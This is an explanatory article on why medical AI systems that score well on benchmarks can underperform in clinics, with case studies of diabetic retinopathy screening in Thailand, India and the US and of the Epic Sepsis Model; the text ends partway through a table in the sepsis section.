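# Why medical AI that scores well on benchmarks can stumble in real clinics

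## What a test score measures and what a clinic needs

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in scans, photographs, health records or a patient's own words and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or advice. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Of those 1,357 devices, 78% were for radiology. Large language models (LLMs) are a newer group of systems that learn from text, answer questions and hold conversations.

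Developers usually test a medical AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with agreed answers used to score and compare systems. Many systems match or beat clinicians on benchmarks, but some of these do worse in clinics, and others work as designed without making patients healthier. The difference between a system's test score and its performance in use is called the evaluation–deployment gap. It has several possible causes, and telling them apart requires some terms from statistics and from the older study of medical tests.

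### How a diagnostic model gets its score

Eye-screening clinics in Thailand and India have used programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. To build such a program, developers start with thousands of photographs, each labelled with the right answer. They use most of these as training data, with an automatic procedure adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. They keep the remaining photographs as a held-out test set and score the finished model on those. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it doesn't protect against a peculiarity that runs through the whole collection, because both sets came from the same hospitals, cameras and years.

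The labels, which count as the correct answers when someone scores a system, come from a reference standard such as a biopsy or the verdict of a panel of specialists. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. Few reference standards are that good, so a model's score measures its agreement with labels that may be wrong.

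Most models return a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold, above which the system raises an alert or refers a patient. That choice is partly medical. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a children's hospital in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that will need surgery. The team set the model's threshold to catch 90% of blockages because the clinicians judged missing one to be especially harmful.

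That 90% is a target for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the system scores a random sick person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

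A clinic uses a model at one threshold, though, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the threshold is a good one. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices on the FDA's list and found that some had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

### Why alerts are less reliable where disease is rare

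A doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient is ill. The measure for that is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease:

PPV = sens × prev / (sens × prev + (1 − spec)(1 − prev))

The numerator is the share of the population that is sick and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that is healthy but flagged by mistake. When a disease is rare, most people tested are healthy, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

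Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers tested it on a set in which half the people had the disease, but a clinic uses it on a population in which 2% do. The counts per 1,000 people are as follows.

| | Test set (50% disease) | Clinic (2% disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 450 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 500 | 980 |
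| Of these, flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 116 |
| PPV | 90% | about 16% |

The formula gives the clinic a PPV of 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.155, so about five out of six alerts are false, even though the system has not become worse at its task. To bring the PPV back up to even 50% at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%. Of the 884 people the system clears, only 2 are ill, but if the clinic cleared everyone, it would still miss only 20 in 1,000.

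Developers have a sound reason to include a high proportion of sick people in a test set. At a prevalence of 2%, they would otherwise have to recruit 25,000 people to measure sensitivity on 500 who have the disease. But readers are wrong to expect the 90% PPV to hold in the clinic, where the disease is rarer.

The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move, which is optimistic. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that neither is a fixed property of a test. Both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, and a study that compares patients only with healthy volunteers may not reflect how the test performs in practice. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but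 few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by detecting signs of age instead of disease.

### How a clinic's data can differ from the test's

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Statisticians write x for the inputs (an image, a set of blood results) and y for the patient's true state, sick or healthy. P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common the disease is, and P(y|x) is the chance of disease given a particular input. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) sort shifts by which of these quantities change and which stay constant. The examples that follow are invented.

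In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between the test and the clinic, while the probability of each outcome given those inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose developers train a model on people over 70 to estimate the risk of kidney disease from age and blood results, and a clinic then uses it on people in their thirties. A given age and set of results carries the same risk in both places, but the model may extrapolate badly because its training data included no one that young.

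A prevalence shift, also called a label shift, changes P(y) but not P(x|y), which is how the disease presents. For example, developers might build a model that recognises influenza from symptoms in summer, when 5% of feverish patients have influenza, and a clinic might use it in January, when 40% do. The virus causes the same fever and cough in both seasons. Sensitivity is measured only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy, so a pure prevalence shift changes neither. It does change PPV, and it alone accounts for the earlier fall from 90% to 16%.

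Risk estimates have the same problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% risk turn out to have the disease. The summer influenza model would give risks that are far too low in January, even if it still ranked patients in the right order. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients well while their calibration worsened. AUC depends only on ranking, so it would not have shown this decline.

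A concept shift changes P(y|x), the relation between input and disease. Suppose specialists lower the blood-pressure reading at which they diagnose hypertension. If the patients and their readings are the same as last year, P(x) is unchanged. But some readings that used to count as healthy now count as hypertensive, and a model trained on last year's labels gets them wrong. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a real example from chest X-rays, where certain hazy patches that had counted as bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, instead be COVID-19.

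*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues that the right remedy depends on the type of shift. A clinic can often handle a change in prevalence by moving the threshold or rescaling the risk estimates. Unfamiliar inputs may call for more training data, and a changed definition of disease calls for new labels.

When a score falls in a real clinic, the drop tends to have a mixture of causes. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a system used at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 in use. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's cases. If the first score came from a similar 48% mix, and if sensitivity and specificity had both held at about 84%, the change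 in prevalence alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.74, roughly half the fall. The researchers name several possible reasons for the rest, including different scanners and the extra clinical information available to the hospital's radiologists when they read the images.

The Toronto kidney model shows how hard it can be to guess why a model fails on new patients. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out cases from its original collection. When Kwong and colleagues ran it on new patients at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At its set threshold, the model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, so the team first adjusted for age and side. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the image format. The original images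 were JPEG files, and many of the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

After retraining, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 on a further group of patients, slightly above its original score. At the working threshold, its sensitivity had risen from 92% to 97%, but its specificity had fallen from 69% to 54%, so the threshold had in effect become more cautious. Comparing only the AUCs would not have revealed this change.

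### When a test measures the wrong thing

A test can include the right patients and still mislead if it doesn't measure what its users say it measures. The degree to which it does is called construct validity, which is a separate matter from shift. In the Toronto study, a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it. That is a reasonable reference standard, but a model that matched it perfectly would be predicting surgeons' decisions, including decisions to perform unnecessary operations. Testing the model in ten more hospitals would not reveal this if all ten used the same label.

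The problem is more serious for LLMs because the claims about them are broader. A common benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, and developers often treat a high score on it as evidence of medical knowledge. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested that inference against hospital records. For each question, they found ten real patients whose doctors' plans included the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis. They compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching patients.

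OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Meta's Llama 3 scored lower on the exam, at 54%, and higher on the real cases, at 48%. Among patients matched to exam questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, its accuracy was 29%, about the same as its overall rate, so a correct exam answer barely predicted whether it would be right about the corresponding patient.

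The experiment has weaknesses, some of which Alaa and colleagues point out. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and a shared diagnosis is a crude way to match an exam question with a patient. The exam also offers a list of answers to choose from, which a patient's record does not. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The method is still useful because it tests the link between exam and practice, which most users of the benchmark had assumed.

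Researchers can make the same kind of substitution when they decide what counts as success. A proxy outcome is something easy to measure, such as the quality of a doctor's notes, that stands in for what matters, such as recovery. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI and classed 74% as positive. Their category of clinical outcomes included diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment alongside symptoms and deaths, so the figure doesn't show that AI made patients healthier in three-quarters of the trials.

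### The steps from output to health

Medical tests rarely improve anyone's health directly. For a diagnostic system to do so, a series of things has to happen:

1. The system receives a usable input. It may reject a blurred photograph as an ungradable image, one too poor to judge.
2. It produces a correct output.
3. A person who can act on the output sees it.
4. That person makes a different decision from the one they would have made anyway.
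5. The resulting treatment helps the patient.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose 1,000 people with a disease come to a clinic. The system can use images from 90% of them and detects the disease in 90% of those, which leaves 810 people. Staff see 80% of the alerts (648), change their plans for half of these patients (324), and the new treatment helps 30% of them, or about 97 people. Raising the system's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would help about five more people. Persuading staff to act on 70% of the alerts they see, instead of 50%, would help about 39 more. A benchmark score measures only how well the system detects disease in usable images, so it can rise with little effect on the number of people helped.

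Each of the later steps can fail by itself. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, cite a trial of scans for low back pain in which the images made doctors more confident of their diagnosis but did not change their treatment plans. They argue that even a changed plan is only a surrogate for better health, because the new treatment may not work for the patients the new test identifies. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that a test that is 99% accurate may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists.

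A test can also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* lists several, such as lower cost, quicker diagnosis and easier access to care. A system that is only as good as a specialist could do a lot of good where there are no specialists, provided that the other steps work.

Different kinds of study test different steps.

| Study design | What researchers do | What it tests |
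|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Score the system on stored cases | Correct output on familiar data |
| External validation | Score the finished system on patients from places or times that played no part in building it | Correct output under distribution shift |
| Silent trial | Run the system on live patients without showing clinicians its output | Usable input and correct output in working conditions |
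| Observed live use | Give clinicians the output and record what they do with it | Whether someone sees it and decides differently |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to work with or without the system | The whole chain, if the trial measures health |

External validation often lowers the score. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. But external validation still uses stored cases that someone has already selected and cleaned. A silent trial runs the model on patients as they arrive, which is how the Toronto team discovered its file-format problem before the model could affect a child's care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such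 studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most of the studies reported AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients.

Clinicians have to see a system's output before anyone can learn whether they trust it, overlook it or find that it slows them down. The reporting guideline DECIDE-AI covers this stage and, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, concentrates on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Observation alone cannot establish what would have happened without the system, since patients may improve for other reasons and doctors might have caught the disease anyway. Random assignment to care with or without the system makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their health beyond what chance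 would produce is due to the system.

Some products do not need their own trial. Staub and colleagues accept that evidence of accuracy may be enough to infer a benefit if earlier trials have proved a treatment effective and the new test finds more patients of much the same kind. The inference is weaker when the test finds milder or earlier disease, as many AI systems are claimed to do, because the earlier trials may not apply to those patients.

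There is much less published evidence for the lower rows of the table. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked at 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe by 2023 and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of them. For 31%, they found evidence of an effect on something beyond the system's own accuracy, such as radiologists' performance, treatment, patients' health or costs. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 American devices to a registered trial, and only 3 to a trial whose main measure was an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death or serious illness. Both counts are probably too low, because the team found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed trials not linked there.

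Studies comparing live AI systems with ordinary care provide stronger evidence that the systems improve the process of care than that they reduce deaths. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine such studies, six of them randomised. Process measures, such as the time until a patient received antibiotics, improved consistently. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

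## Eye screening for diabetes in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and abnormal new vessels grow in the most advanced stage, called proliferative retinopathy. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina, which is called macular oedema. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that half of eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years without treatment, and that laser treatment and injections into the eye reduce the risk. Patients often notice nothing until late, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and typically refer anyone with moderate or worse disease to an ophthalmologist.

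Reading an eye photograph takes more training than taking one, which a nurse can learn to do. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. In 2013 the health ministry started a national programme that aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes in each region. By 2019 it had not screened even half of the people with diabetes in any year, partly because it had too few trained people to grade the photographs.

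*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the programme worked before AI. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes and looked at the pictures. Most nurses could tell that a retina was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They emailed an ophthalmologist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks of patients, and received answers one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying pictures by instant message, which usually brought a reply within days. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

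### Two tests on stored photographs

The first evidence for the system was an accuracy study that Gulshan and colleagues at Google published in 2016. According to Brant and colleagues, the developers trained a model on more than 130,000 retinal photographs from an American screening network and three sets from Indian hospitals. They then tested it on 9,963 photographs of 4,997 patients in the United States and 1,748 photographs of 874 patients in France. On the American set, the model had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% at a threshold that favoured specificity, and 97.5% and 93.4% at one that favoured sensitivity. The French results were within about three percentage points of these. The AUC on the American set was 0.991, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists.

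None of those patients were Thai, so Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues externally validated a later version of the model on photographs from Thailand's own screening archive. They compared it with the programme's 13 graders, one from each region, who were general ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians. On 25,326 photographs, the model's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 97%, against 74% for the graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%.

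The study's reference standard is one reason the model's 97% sensitivity looks better than it should. A panel of retinal specialists ruled on disagreements between the model and the local grader that could affect a referral, but where the two agreed, the researchers mostly took the shared answer as correct. If both missed the same disease, the researchers counted the patient as healthy. The panel checked 5% of the agreements and upheld 96% of those. But because most of the photographs showed no serious disease, even a small share of shared mistakes meant many missed cases. When the researchers extended the panel's verdicts to all the photographs, the model's sensitivity fell to 86% and the graders' to 61%.

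The study also scored only gradable photographs. The researchers excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because the model, the local grader or both had judged them too poor to read. They warned that this may have inflated the model's performance. A clinic still has to decide what to do with patients whose photographs are too poor to read.

The model's strictness about image quality was partly justified. The specialists reviewed a sample of the photographs on which the model and a grader disagreed about quality, and they agreed with the model 71% of the time. Many of the rejected photographs were probably too poor for anyone to judge safely.

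### The system in eleven clinics

Emma Beede, a Google researcher who studies how people use the company's products, and her colleagues next watched nurses use the system. Over eight months, they visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they observed eye screenings and interviewed the nurses. A separate study in the clinics measured the system's accuracy. Observations and interviews can show what happens before and after the model reads a photograph, but they cannot measure its sensitivity.

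The first problem was lighting, because pupils narrow in a bright room, which lets less light into the eye and darkens the photograph. Clinics varied in how dark they could make the room, and nurses were photographing patients quickly. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to reject poor photographs to avoid unreliable results, but this left many patients without a result.

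The study's original rules required every patient with an ungradable image to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The requirement also frustrated nurses, especially when they could see no disease in a rejected image. Some spent time retaking or editing images so that the system would accept them.

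The second problem was the internet connection, which slowed a system meant to make screening faster. The model ran on remote servers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes.

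Before the system arrived, some nurses hoped it would teach them to grade photographs or back up their readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. When the system worked, it did help nurses, who could tell patients about positive results immediately and refer them sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that the system had made one nurse "unstoppable" and that she had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

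The researchers also changed how they handled ungradable images during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also meant that specialists had to read some of the images that the system was supposed to read for them.

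### What rejected photographs do to a screening programme

The effect of ungradable images depends on what the clinic does after the system fails to give a result. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have disease that needs a referral. The system has the 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity of the 2019 test, but gives no result for 21% of both sick and healthy patients. Of the 100 sick people, 21 get no result, and the system flags 77 of the other 79. Of the 900 healthy people, 189 get no result and 28 get a false alarm.

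The last column of the table gives the programme's effective sensitivity, the share of all the sick people who reach a specialist.

| What happens after screening | Appointments booked | Appointments kept | Sick people who reach a specialist (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic refers everyone without a result, and all attend | 315 | 315 | 98 |
| The clinic sends everyone without a result home | 105 | 105 | 77 |
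| The clinic refers everyone without a result, but only half of them attend | 315 | 210 | 87 |
| The clinic refers everyone without a result, but only half of all referred patients attend | 315 | 158 | 49 |

Referring patients whose photographs are rejected triples the number of appointments. It adds 210 people, of whom 21 have the disease. This one-in-ten rate is the same as among all the clinic's patients, because in this example rejection is unrelated to disease. Sending the rejected patients home keeps the specialists' workload low but cuts effective sensitivity from 98% to 77%. Even perfect sensitivity on gradable images would raise that figure only to 79%.

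The example probably overstates the system's performance, because it assumes that the system rejects sick and healthy people at the same rate. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested a different product on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Germany. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 10.5% of the patients, and the system could not analyse those of another 26.1%. The average age was 46 among patients who got a result and over 60 among those who did not. Only 32% of people with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. Staff also had more trouble photographing patients with advanced disease, and failed with about a third of those who had severe retinopathy in a given eye. A test that leaves such people out therefore misses many of the patients it is most important to find.

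### The 2022 Thai study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on the system's use with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its recommendation immediately, and a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safeguard. The researchers scored both against a panel of retina specialists on detecting vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema.

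| | AI system | Specialist over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

This study was a harder test than the one in 2019. It used patients arriving for screening instead of archived photographs, and it compared the system with retina specialists instead of the programme's usual mix of general ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. The system still found more of the serious disease than the specialists did, at almost the same specificity. Despite the problems in the clinics, the model could read a usable photograph about as well as a specialist.

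Getting usable photographs was still difficult. The system rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study, according to Retinal Physician. The researchers also excluded some of the hardest cases, people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. Of the patients analysed, 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its 60% target and referred patients at that rate, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or roughly 570 per ophthalmologist.

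The study did not measure how many of the referred patients went to their appointments. In a 2022 commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee list attendance at these appointments among the benefits that the study implied but did not prove, along with a lighter workload for human graders and more efficient use of resources. They also point out that patients might find no specialist care available after a referral. Because every patient had the AI screening, the study could not show whether it preserved more of patients' sight than the old system would have.

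### Large-scale use in India

The same Google system has been used for longer in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The Aravind Eye Hospitals had screened more than 600,000 people there with it by the time Brant and colleagues published an audit in 2025. About once a quarter, the team randomly sampled photographs from 45 sites and sent each photograph to three American ophthalmologists. The final sample covered 4,537 patients seen between 2019 and 2023.

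For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system's sensitivity on gradable photographs was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It underrated four severe cases as moderate, but a moderate grade also led to a referral, so every severe case in the sample was referred. With 146 such cases, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%. The positive predictive value was only 51%, because just 3.7% of the patients had disease this severe.

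These are good results for a system after several years in use, and few companies have published anything similar. They still share the limitation of the 2019 study, because the accuracy figures cover only gradable photographs. The audit also kept only images on which all three ophthalmologists agreed, which probably removed some of the most difficult cases. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, close to the rate in the Thai clinics several years earlier, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. For patients over 60, the system rejected 32.5%, more than double the rate for younger people.

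Staff at Aravind's clinics could take up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them failed, use drops to widen the pupil. At many sites an ophthalmologist also examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely, so a rejected photograph did less harm than it would have in a clinic with no eye doctor. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, but they do not report how many received treatment.

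Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, did follow patients after referral, though on a much smaller scale, in Punjab in northern India. They first tested three commercial systems on 250 patients. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%, and one system reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes when human graders found it in 27%. They had already dropped a fourth system because its specificity was too low, even though it had FDA authorisation.

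The team picked the best of the three, asked the company for improvements and installed it in a community health centre. Because poor light ruins photographs, they sealed the windows of a room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes before the camera flashed. The system then accepted 99.5% of the eyes. That rate doesn't show that the team had solved the Thai problem, because human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable and the system had accepted nearly all of those 50. Many of the 50 had cataracts. A system can get a low rejection rate by reading photographs it should reject, so the rate means little unless someone checks the accepted images. This system's sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 79%, and it found only about a quarter of the cases of macular oedema.

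The clinic referred 64 people. A month later the researchers phoned them, reached 28, and learned that 9 had followed the advice. Some of those they couldn't reach may have gone too, so the true share is at least 14%. Of the 9 who went, 5 went to places that offered no eye care. One of the others received laser treatment and another was advised to have injections. The most common reason for not going was the harvest, which 11 people mentioned. At this clinic, dropping out after the system gave its result kept far more patients from getting care than wrong results did.

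Google is expanding its own system in both countries. In 2024 it licensed the model to Indian and Thai companies that plan to provide six million free screenings over ten years, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant.

### Another system in American primary care

Ungradable images are also a problem in richer countries and for systems other than Google's. IDx-DR was the first AI system of any kind that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the result. The FDA based its authorisation on a trial that the system's inventor described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). After four hours of training, existing staff at ten primary care sites photographed 900 people with diabetes. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more than mild retinopathy, and it gave a result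 for 96.1% of the patients who had a reference grading.

The system's sensitivity was 87% in the trial, whereas an almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop and offer several reasons for it. Part of it came from a stricter reference standard. In the laboratory, experts set the standard using the same photographs that the system analyzed. In the trial, they had wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by professional photographers, which could show disease that the system's pictures did not.

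Stanford University then put IDx-DR into seven primary care and diabetes clinics around San Francisco. Dow, Khan and colleagues found in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* that IDx-DR gave no result at 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%) over 12 months. An experienced retina specialist could read the photographs from 93% of visits.

Most of the difference from the trial is due to eye drops. The trial's staff used drops to widen the pupils of patients whose photographs failed, and 23.6% of participants needed them before the system would give a result. Stanford's clinics used no drops. Without them, the trial's success rate would have been about 76% instead of 96%, much closer to Stanford's 63%. Clinics have reasons to avoid drops, since they carry a small medical risk and staff in some places may not be allowed to give them. But a clinic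 that omits them is not following the procedure the trial tested.

Staff skill accounts for some of the rest. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of gradable visits at Stanford rose from 62.3% to 71.2% after the programme gave staff more training and monitored how they used the cameras. In the German study, the share of patients whose photographs the system could not analyse fell from 47% on a medical student's first day to zero on the fourth, but rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. Staff at a clinic that screens a few patients a month may never get enough practice.

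Stanford also had retina specialists review the cases that IDx-DR rejected or flagged as positive. They could read the photographs from 88% of the rejected visits. Compared with an in-person examination, IDx-DR alone had a sensitivity of 95.5% but a specificity of only 60.3%. Having a specialist review only the positive results raised specificity to 98.2% with no loss of sensitivity. These accuracy figures are rough, because they come from 80 visits and most of the patients examined were there because of a positive or ungradable result. The arrangement is still attractive because specialists read only some of the photographs, but it gives up diagnosis without a doctor, the feature that set IDx-DR apart.

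### National programmes

Countries with established screening programmes avoid many of these problems. England invites people with diabetes to regular screening, routinely widens their pupils and has trained staff grade the photographs. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 comparison of eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits from north-east London. All eight found at least 95.8% of the proliferative disease, against 96.4% for the human graders who make the first assessment. The false alarm rate for people with no retinopathy ranged from 4.3% for the best system to 61.4% for the worst. If England used AI as a first filter and sent every positive case to a human grader, the best system would remove 77% of visits from the graders' queue and the worst 26%. Two products with nearly the same sensitivity for the most dangerous disease could therefore differ greatly in their value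 to the service.

Most national screening programmes had not widely adopted this technology by 2026, according to the same review. Two exceptions are Scotland, which has used older software for automated filtering since 2011, and Singapore, which uses a deep-learning system nationally, backed by human graders.

The clearest benefit shown in a randomised trial is better access to screening. Researchers assigned young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or an ordinary referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. The camera is in the clinic so that patients can easily be examined during an appointment they are already attending. The review reports the number of completed examinations, which is a proxy for patients' sight.

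England's diabetic eye screening programme started in 2003 with human graders, years before Google trained its model. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least fifty years. Better treatment of diabetes may have contributed, so the change cannot be attributed to screening alone.

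## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Diabetic retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, so a screening programme can wait days or weeks for a result. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within days. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) puts adult sepsis hospitalisations in the United States at 1.7 million a year. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

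Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and the first hours matter most. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% relative increase in mortality, so an hour's delay would raise a 10% risk of death to about 10.4%. Recognising sepsis in time is hard. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notes that common symptoms such as fever and a fast heart rate can resemble those of other conditions. Software that checks every patient's record day and night might pick up cases that busy staff miss.

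### How the Epic Sepsis Model raises an alert

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use electronic health records sold by Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, those encounters took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

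The original model is a penalised logistic regression. It takes facts from the record, such as a heart rate, a laboratory result or a drug order, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient and each b is its weight. "Penalised" means the training procedure discouraged large weights, which makes a model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data.

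The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, the software alerts staff. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. A patient who stays four days receives several hundred scores, and one high score is enough to set off an alert.

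### The Michigan validation

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation that found an AUC of 0.63. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations (7%). The team excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received the model's alerts, so the alerts they counted are those the model would have raised at a threshold of 6.

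The published figures are enough to rebuild the full table of right and wrong alerts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
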